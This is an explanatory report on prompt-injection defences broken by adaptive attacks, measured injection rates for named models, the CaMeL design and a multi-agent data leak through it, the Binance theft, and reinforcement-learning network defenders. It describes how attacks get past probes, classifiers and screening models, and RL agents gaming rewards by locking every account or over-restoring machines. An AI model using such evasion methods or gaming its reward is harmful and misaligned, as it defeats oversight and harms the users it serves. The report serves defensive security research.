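Removing any of the conditions also makes the agent less useful. An assistant that handles someone's correspondence has to read strangers' messages, look up private information and reply. A security agent has to read logs that record whatever an intruder typed. An agent with lasting memory may also read outside text in one session and act on it in another.

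### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

If developers want an agent with all three, they need some way to make it ignore injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

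The researchers used attacks that repeatedly try a piece of text on the defended model, score the result and use the score to choose the next text. One version trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write the attacks, another kept and varied the most successful ones, and a third used gradients. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Meant to stop | Success of the adaptive attack |
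|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, tuned on earlier attacks | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Injection | Every case tested |
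| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate model screens the text | Injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate model screens the text | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | Injection | 95% |

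MetaSecAlign originally let through 2 percent of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 percent of the benchmark's fixed attacks. Data Sentinel originally missed almost no attacks, according to its designers.

The results come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't show how much effort a criminal would need, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and the attacker could see the screening models' confidence scores when attacking them. But keeping MELON's design secret added little protection, since an attack designed without knowledge of it still succeeded 76 percent of the time.

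On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office procedure, so a screening model could not block them without also blocking many legitimate messages. Tramèr's proof predicts the same difficulty for detectors of deceptive inputs.

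The trained defences failed much as image models do when their adversarial training uses a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still recommend screening models as one part of a defence, because these models are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Injection rates in 2026

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, selected 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios from its public competitions and measured how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts. According to Anthropic, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1 percent for one attempt and 1.0 percent for 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2 percent for 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 percent.

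In late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, and an attacker given ten attempts succeeded in 33.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan has since changed the scenarios and attacks, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

Even a rate of 0.1 percent matters when attempts are cheap. If it applied to each of a thousand inboxes that received the same e-mail, the attacker could expect one success. Repeated attempts on a single target are harder to predict. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

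1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 4.7 percent, this gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured rate for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts was 63 percent, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

Gray Swan also trains an adaptive attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and tests it on the same ones, with 200 attempts at each. A first version succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87 percent. The table gives the stronger version's results with and without probes, which check tool outputs for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models could reason before they answered.

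| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

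The probes stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against three of the four models, but an attacker who kept trying still succeeded in nearly every scenario. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because a real attacker seldom knows the target in such detail and risks detection with each failed attempt.

Another safeguard made Fable 5.1 look worse. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened with about 64 percent of the requests in this test, and they included every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. This doesn't prove that it would have resisted the diverted attacks, which may have been the most dangerous ones. Still, the test shows that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can leave an agent more vulnerable to another.

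The rates were lower in other settings. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface. In 110 web-browsing scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check on the agent's actions. But Anthropic's red team had developed those attacks against an older model, so they were not tailored to the new defences.

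An independent test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how much tailoring an attack to its target can matter. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no injection succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

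These results are compatible. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4 percent, but only for attacks like those tested. Rehberger's sample was too small to estimate a rate precisely, but one different attack was enough to show that the commissioned result did not cover every attack.

### How CaMeL keeps outside text from choosing actions

All the defences so far depend on a model recognising or resisting the attacker's text. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which instead stops that text from reaching the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two language models.

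Suppose a user asks the agent to pay today's invoice from a printing firm. The first model, the planner, receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but never the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. The second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the two values. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.

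If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, no mail is forwarded, because the program has no step that does this. The instruction may still corrupt the second model's output, but the model can only return a wrong value. As with a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the structure of the task before the outside text arrives, and the text can only supply values.

An attacker who changes the account number can still make the program pay the wrong person, even though it carries out exactly the planned steps. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call, then allows or refuses the call. A policy might refuse payments to any account number that came from an e-mail and isn't in the user's address book. Someone has to write such policies,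 and this one would also block the first payment to every genuine new supplier.

CaMeL can't ensure that what the second model reports is accurate. An attacker can still make that model return a false summary, for example, which the user may believe. If the plan contains alternatives, such as paying at once or asking for approval, false data can also influence which one the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

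### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks on AgentDojo with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls this performance comparable and says CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's injection attacks.

The loss comes mainly from CaMeL's planner having to write a program for tool output it will never see, which requires an exact description of the format each tool returns. An ordinary agent can open a document, see how it is laid out and then decide what to do next. Some tasks don't fit the design at all, such as doing whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, because CaMeL is designed to prevent outside text from choosing the agent's actions.

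CaMeL reduced task completion more in later tests on harder work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two most capable, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Models that plan better seem to perform better under CaMeL's restrictions, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve, even if CaMeL doesn't change.

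They also found that a system of several agents can be vulnerable even when each agent is protected. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents handled the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator's order to the messaging agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole order as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

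Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that some request will cause an agent to put untrusted data into another agent's instructions in any system that meets three conditions: agents instruct each other in ordinary language, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents are free to use one tool's result in their next call. The problem is therefore not limited to a single badly written agent.

Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of it. The other carries data, with its labels, which the receiving planner can't read. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for the two strongest models.

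They measured security on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
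| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

CaMeL had few successful attacks left to prevent for the two strongest models, so whether a company should give up 13 points of completed work to use it depends on how much the company trusts the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the absence of successful attacks against GPT-5.5 may only reflect the attacks in the test, as it did for Claude Code in the commissioned test. CaMeL's protection against new actions does not depend on which attacks were tested, provided the interpreter has no bugs.

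The experiments used no policies on data, so the completion rates don't account for tasks that such policies would block. *CaMeLoT* lets developers specify more kinds of rules by using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It checks a plan against these rules before the plan runs, and can also require that certain steps eventually happen. A developer could thus reject an unsafe plan at the start rather than stopping the agent partway through.

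### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Fadilpašić reported in *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

Binance says the hackers spent months breaking in. They used a sham recruitment process and a tampered download for developers, then reached the devices of its wallet engineers with the help of Binance's own internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets by 31 October. It has also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews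 and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (2026).

The press disagreed about the cause. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blamed staff who let AI write their software, while *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) emphasised the recruitment trick. Both contributed to the theft, which might have failed if either had been missing.

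The less familiar part of the attack was its use of the victim's own AI tools. Sham recruitment and tampered downloads don't require AI, and North Korean groups had used both in earlier cryptocurrency thefts.

Binance described its AI tools as compromised, but that does not show that the hackers used prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer or credentials may be able to give an internal tool instructions directly, without hiding them in a document. CaMeL would offer little protection in that case, because its planner treats any input from the user's account as trusted.

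## Training agents to defend networks, and testing them against adaptive attackers

When an intruder takes over an employee's computer, as in the Binance theft, someone has to notice, isolate the affected machines and clean them before the intruder gets further. Companies already automate some of this work with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reset a machine when a particular alert appears. Autonomous cyber defence would replace those rules with an agent that has learned how to respond. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that over the last five years, the main way to build such agents has become reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

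### Observations, actions and a reward

An agent can't practise on a working network, because its early mistakes would take healthy machines out of service. Instead, it trains in a simulator that contains a set of machines, an attacker and sometimes ordinary users. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action such as isolating or restoring a machine, and gets a reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, gives some typical reward values: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 when the agent restores a machine and +0.1 when it leaves the network alone.

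The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, set γ to 0.97, so a penalty 23 steps further off counts about half as much. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Dudman and Bull's agents trained for about a million steps, or 2,000 episodes of 500 steps, where an episode is one simulated attack from start to finish.

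Reward sizes determine how readily the agent intervenes. Suppose ten steps remain, the −2 penalty applies at every step, and the agent must restore a suspicious machine now or leave it alone. If the machine is compromised, leaving it alone loses 20 points. Restoring it loses 1 point and forgoes the 0.1 for doing nothing. The agent therefore does better on average by restoring whenever the chance of compromise is above 1.1/20, or 5.5 percent. At that threshold, about 17 of every 18 machines it restores are healthy, a ratio the designer of the rewards may not have intended.

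The agent also has to estimate that chance from incomplete evidence. An intruder with a stolen password may cause no alert, so a clean network and a compromised one can produce the same observation. Researchers call such a problem partially observable. A common remedy is to show the agent several recent observations at once, or to use a neural network with internal memory, so that the agent can link an odd login to an odd connection ten steps later.

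### The CAGE challenges

Researchers mostly compare their defenders on the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, public competitions supported by a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. In the fourth, in 2024, several agents defended a larger network together.

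The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three groups: users' computers, company servers, and an operational group with one critical server. The attacker starts on a user's computer and tries to disrupt the critical server. The defender can examine a machine, set up a decoy service that raises an alert when accessed, remove malicious programs, or restore the machine to a known safe state. Restoring carries a penalty because it interrupts the people using the machine. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line takes the shortest path to the critical server, while Meander takes over every machine in one group before moving to the next.

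The winners of the first challenge trained one policy against each of these attackers and a third to choose between them, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), their agent averaged −8.09 against B-line and −4.58 against Meander over 100 steps, where a perfect score is zero. Each step with the critical server compromised lost the agent 10 points, so B-line held the server for less than one step per episode on average.

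Competitions such as CAGE 2 pose small problems by the standards of reinforcement learning. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, counted 158 possible defensive actions in CAGE 2, of which the winning entry considered only 36. The entry's neural networks had 20,938 parameters in total, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. By the paper's calculation, even ten computers, each running ten programs with ten security settings apiece, would give a defender a thousand possible actions.

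CAGE 4 is more realistic. Five agents each defend a different part of a network of up to 112 machines. Some intrusion alerts are false, and some intrusions trigger no alert. Actions take time, so an agent that starts restoring a machine can do nothing else for five steps. The score falls when the attacker does damage, and also when simulated users can't work or reach a service.

Most agents trained in these simulators work on only one network, because their neural networks have a fixed set of inputs and outputs for each machine. If a company adds a laptop, someone has to redesign and retrain the agent. Dudman and Bull avoided this by converting the network into a graph, which the agent summarises in a fixed-length list. The agent then chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary software identifies the machine. This let them train a single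 agent and use copies of it in all five parts of CAGE 4. Its average score was −2,048, compared with −2,825 for standard agents and −6,650 for no defence.

The two defenders that other researchers use as references score far better. KEEP, which also represents the network as a graph, has a published score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert, which divides the work into sub-tasks, scores −129.53. Rice and colleagues reproduced both results but found that small score differences on CAGE 4 mean little. The standard evaluation does not control the agent's own random choices, so two identical policies can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, while the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. Rice and colleagues also found that 41.4 percent of KEEP's loss came from a one-point penalty for every restore, which the challenge's published reward tables do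 not list.

### From the simulator to a real network

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence research programme, which produced four training environments of increasing realism. The simplest, Yawning Titan, treats a network as an abstract graph. PrimAITE simulates network activity in more detail, Imaginary Yak runs real software on virtual machines, and PalisAIDE adds physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE and then use it on the real machines of PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues report some success at this, after significant engineering effort. By 2024, the programme's trained agents had defended networks of at most about twenty machines, while a large organisation may have thousands.

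An agent needs extra software to operate outside its simulator. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an interface that converts real network events into the simulator's terms and the agent's choices into commands. Even an agent with a good policy can fail if this translation loses information. The paper also notes that most researchers test their agents only in the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success rates fell as low as 66 percent when agents moved from a simulation to an emulated network, which runs real software. The "operational network" in *FOE-Dreamer* is also emulated, with no real attackers or users.

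Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in June 2023. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that lead to useless behaviour

An agent can earn a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a defender that earns a perfect score by locking every account, because its only penalty is one point for each malicious login. A small penalty for locked accounts may not help. At 0.001 points per account, the penalty for locking out 500 employees is half a point, which is still less than the penalty for one malicious login.

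Dudman and Bull saw a similar result when they gave some standard agents a new reward based on the health of each agent's own part of the network, with no penalty for restoring machines and no direct measure of whether users could reach services. The agents learned to score well on this reward, but their official CAGE 4 score averaged −6,300, barely better than no defence and worse than the −5,150 averaged by agents that acted at random. They restored machines and blocked traffic too often. The same reward worked for the agents with only five general actions, which could not block traffic, so the harm a bad reward does depends partly on what the agent can do.

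Developers usually respond to such failures by adding more penalties and bonuses. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether simpler rewards would work better in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained agents in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, with 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting.

To compare agents with different rewards, they needed a measure that did not depend on any of the rewards. They counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and used the higher number. If an attacker takes over a third machine and the defender cleans it within the same step, the count at the end is two, although three machines were briefly compromised.

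| Reward in Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, Yawning Titan | Compromised machines, MiniCAGE | Worst 5% of episodes, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 when no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 when none is, −1 when all are | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 when all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Standard reward with many penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

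In MiniCAGE, the first three rewards also depend on whether the attacker is still confined to users' computers and whether the critical server is disrupted.

In Yawning Titan, the two reward functions that gave agents credit for a clean network worked much better than the others. In one setting with 50 machines, the attacker always moved first, struck in 90 percent of steps and never failed, so the lowest possible average was 0.9 compromised machines. All 25 agents trained with each of these two rewards reached that minimum, while agents trained with the standard reward averaged 10.05.

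The penalty of one point per compromised machine did badly even though it matches the goal almost exactly. An agent maximises this reward by keeping every machine clean, just as with the simplest reward. The difference therefore probably lies in how well the algorithm learns from each reward, so checking that a reward matches the goal is not enough. It is clearer why penalising only total defeat failed. As the defender improves, total defeat becomes rare, and the agent gets almost no information about how to improve further. Rewarding a clean network avoids this because every episode starts with one.

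The advantage in MiniCAGE was much smaller, and the standard reward did better on two measures. Agents trained with it had fewer compromised machines in their worst episodes, and the attacker disrupted the critical server 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 times for the simplest reward. But agents trained with the simplest reward let the attacker gain high-level access to company servers 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 times for the standard reward. They also restored machines less often, although restoring carried no penalty. Choosing between these agents requires judging how much worse it is to lose the critical server than an ordinary one, which only the standard reward is meant to quantify.

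### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to security. They looked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in every paper. In 71.2 percent of the papers, the researchers had not fully shown that training had settled on a stable policy. Two thirds did not adequately account for variation between training runs, and 60.6 percent did not properly handle partial observation. About 55 percent did not adequately account for change over time, most often because they assumed that the attacker's behaviour was fixed.

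These figures include partial cases. Two reviewers judged each paper independently and agreed 81.5 percent of the time before discussing their differences. Only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence, and the review left out systems of several cooperating agents, such as those in CAGE 4. The percentages therefore describe security research that uses reinforcement learning in general, and may not hold for network defenders.

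In the review's own experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, and tested each defender against all three.

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

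The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander, although both attackers have the same actions and the same target. Training on the mixture of attackers avoided losses this large, but the resulting agent lost about twice as many points to B-line as the B-line specialist and about 30 percent more to Meander than the Meander specialist. Robust image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on ordinary images.

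McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training reduces the harm from a changing attacker, which is true when the alternative is a specialist facing the wrong attacker. Against a mix of attackers, however, the mixed defender scored −60.2, hardly different from the B-line specialist's −61.4, and the margins of error overlap. Its worst result, −79.2, was practically the same as the Meander specialist's −79.0. The winners of the first CAGE challenge avoided the loss in performance from mixed training by keeping their specialists separate and choosing between them, but that works only if one of the specialists suits the attacker they face.

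### Attackers that learn from feedback

B-line and Meander behave the same way whatever the defender does. In *Trident: How to Break Deep Reinforcement Learning Cyber Defenses*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) tested four CAGE 4 defenders, each against a separate attacker that learned from the results of earlier episodes. The defenders did not learn in response. The scores below are averages over 500 episodes.

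| Defender | Score against the default attacker | Score against the learned attacker | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL, expert version | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Independent agents | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

The average increase of 628 percent means the loss was a little over seven times as large as before. The score adds up penalties for interrupted work, unreachable services and disruption at every step, so one machine that stays compromised can add many points to the loss. The attacker therefore did not necessarily take over seven times as many machines or succeed seven times as often.

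The percentage also depends heavily on how well each defender did at the start. The second version of H-MARL lost an extra 1,301 points and the expert version only 717, but the second version's percentage increase is far smaller because it was already doing badly. The four defenders' combined losses rose by 376 percent. In CyberWheel, a different simulator where defenders earn positive scores, the learned attacker cut the score by 99 percent, from 4,575 to 36.

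Masukawa and colleagues argue that the defenders had learned to rely on the default attacker's fixed habits. Rice and colleagues' results suggest that the default attacker is also mild. Their hand-written attacker did no learning and concentrated on disruption. H-MARL's expert version scored −843 against it, almost the same as against Masukawa and colleagues' learned attacker. KEEP scored −1,116, but the learned attacker did considerably more damage to KEEP. A good score against the default attacker is therefore poor evidence that a defender can handle a more determined one.

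The experiment gave the attacker an important advantage by letting it practise against an exact copy of the defender for thousands of episodes. Few criminals could do this with a company's defender, though they might come close if it were a commercial product that anyone could buy, as Cylance's antivirus was.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) found that some defenders resist attackers trained against them much better than others. They tested the winner of CAGE 2, which has separate policies for the scripted attackers B-line and Meander and a rule for choosing between them. Neither attacker ever disrupted the critical server. An attacker trained against this defender, with no new abilities, disrupted it in 66 percent of steps. An attacker trained the same way against KEEP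 never disrupted the server.

### Training against new attackers and on new networks

One response to these results is to train the attacker and defender together, so that each keeps adapting to the other. Hicks and colleagues recommend this where feasible, and suggest that it may reveal new attack strategies before criminals find them. Training this way is harder than training against a scripted attacker, because the defender's task changes whenever the attacker improves. The defender may also forget how to handle earlier attackers, as Novo and Morla's traffic detectors did when trained only on the latest altered traffic.

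Potteiger and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the old attackers in the training. They gave the attacker in CAGE 2 two new abilities: flooding a machine with traffic, and an intrusion method that the defender notices 10 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. They first trained new attackers to use these abilities against KEEP, then retrained KEEP against both the new attackers and the old ones, B-line and Meander.

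| New abilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after retraining | B-line, before retraining | B-line, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −14.9 | −17.8 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −14.9 | −19.1 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −14.9 | −24.9 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −14.9 | −21.2 |

With both abilities, the attacker disrupted the critical server in 63 percent of steps before KEEP was retrained and in none afterwards. After retraining, KEEP scored between 3 and 10 points lower against B-line and between 2 and 5 lower against Meander, which is a small loss compared with the improvement. But Potteiger and colleagues report no test in which they then retrained the attacker. The adapted defender has beaten the attacker it trained against, much as the published defences against prompt injection had beaten the attacks their designers tried.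 Retraining the attacker would show whether KEEP had learned to handle stealth and flooding in general or only one way of using them.

Someone also had to define the two new abilities before either side could train on them, because co-training can find new ways to combine a simulator's actions but can't add new ones.

Another response is to vary the network during training. KEEP's developers trained it on a single layout of the CAGE 4 network, and Rice and colleagues compared this with training on a fresh layout each time. The agent trained on a single layout was ahead at every check before the last, but finished 70.4 points behind. This is weak evidence, because they made the comparison only once and their other training runs using the same method finished up to 126.7 points apart. The result does fit the British programme's experience that agents trained on more layouts did better on layouts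 they had never seen.

### What the simulators leave out

In most simulators, the attacker and defender take turns. Real attackers don't wait their turn, and the order of play strongly affects how well a defender performs. McFadden and colleagues' defender scored −17.2 when it moved before the attacker, as it had in training, and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second was hurt much less when the order changed, with its score falling from −15.8 to −21.0. In Bates and colleagues' tests on 50 machines, even defenders trained with the best reward left an average of 18 machines compromised when the order was random.

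Episodes are also short, lasting 100 steps in Bates and colleagues' experiments and 500 in CAGE 4, and the network returns to a clean state after each one. Hicks and colleagues note that some intruders enter a network months or years before they act. An agent trained only on short episodes has no chance to learn that a minor alert may explain a theft months later.

If simulated users behave too regularly, the agent learns to treat anything unusual as a sign of an attack, but real users install odd programs, work at night and forget their passwords. Some simulators also give the agent information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of the machines that are actually compromised. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations and recommend building the agent's observations from the output of existing detection tools.

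Using real detection tools would make the tests more realistic, but it would also expose the agent to attacks that work on those tools. An intruder who can fool a malware detector can hide a compromised machine from an agent that relies on the detector. One who can trigger false alarms might get the agent to restore healthy machines and interrupt the company's work. Hicks and colleagues mention one early environment, FARLAND, whose attackers try to break in and also manipulate what the defender observes. B-line and Meander only try to break in, so a defender's score against them does not measure how well it would handle false evidence.

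## Using learned defences in live networks

Security teams already use learned tools in live networks, though mostly for narrower jobs than the simulated defenders perform. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) described systems that recognise malware, catch phishing mail and notice suspicious behaviour, mainly to support human staff. CrowdStrike, a large security company, then fed about 250 billion events a day to its models and employed a team of experts to oversee them. In a 2019 survey from ESET, which sells security products with some machine learning in them, 82 percent of respondents from US, British and German businesses said their company used such a product.

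Language models now do some of the work that follows detection. In triage, a model reads incoming alerts and picks out the ones that deserve attention. The security software company Elastic offers language-model triage that works on whole chains of attack. Other agents investigate a problem and propose a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes how such agents usually work in IT operations, the daily running of a company's computer systems. An alert starts the agent, which then queries the system's telemetry (the logs, performance measurements and request records that software produces automatically). Once it reaches a confident diagnosis, it submits the diagnosis and a repair.

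These agents vary in how much they may do without an engineer's approval. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) notes that some tools apply fixes automatically, while others only suggest scripts. It is unclear how many companies allow automatic fixes. Small automatic actions are routine, such as a mail filter blocking an attachment. Agents that have learned a whole response strategy are much rarer, and Rice and colleagues knew of none in production that had learned one by reinforcement learning.

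### Hoffman's three reasons and the later evidence

Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (December 2021) gives three reasons why cyber defence is harder for machine learning than most tasks: attackers can probe constantly, they supply the data that define an attack, and the environment keeps changing.

Constant probing sets cyber defence apart even from other contests with an opponent. Autonomous weapons, in Hoffman's comparison, meet their enemies only from time to time, and those enemies change more slowly. Sven Krasser, CrowdStrike's chief scientist, has put a figure on the problem. An attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99 percent chance of beating a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks. If the tries are independent, the chance is

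1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

Real attempts may not be independent, since repeated prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than a calculation assuming independence predicts. A live detector raises an alarm whenever it catches an attempt, so Krasser's attacker would set off 99 alarms on average before the first success. Probing is most useful where failure has no consequences for the attacker. For example, malware authors can test their files on public scanners, and the attackers that did so much damage to the CAGE 4 defenders had practised on exact copies of those defenders.

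Hoffman also thought that most laboratory attacks on malware classifiers posed little real threat, because the altered file stops working or another check catches it. Since then, however, Nasr and colleagues' PDF has got past Gmail's other checks, and some of the altered programs in *PhantomCall* have got past commercial antivirus engines. But delivering a file is only one step in an intrusion. If an intruder must take five steps, and the defender has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes all five unseen about 3 percent of the time.

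A detector learns to recognise attacks from examples of attacks, so attackers control part of its training data. Hoffman gives the example of an intruder who gradually trains a detector to treat the intruder's presence as normal. Experiments such as Yang, Lie and Papernot's have shown that attackers can steer what a detector learns, though not reliably, and there is little evidence of this in real networks.

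Language-model agents have broadened the problem Hoffman described. An attacker can influence such an agent without tampering with its training, because the agent reads logs and messages that the attacker partly wrote and may act on them immediately.

Hoffman's point about constant change has held up best. Alam and colleagues' Android malware detector, for example, did far worse without monthly updates. Change also worsens the other two problems, because each retraining may add attackers' files to the training data and make earlier security tests out of date. Hoffman also warned that a vendor whose customers mostly face opportunistic criminals may tune its detector to those criminals and leave it weak against a sophisticated attacker with a particular target.

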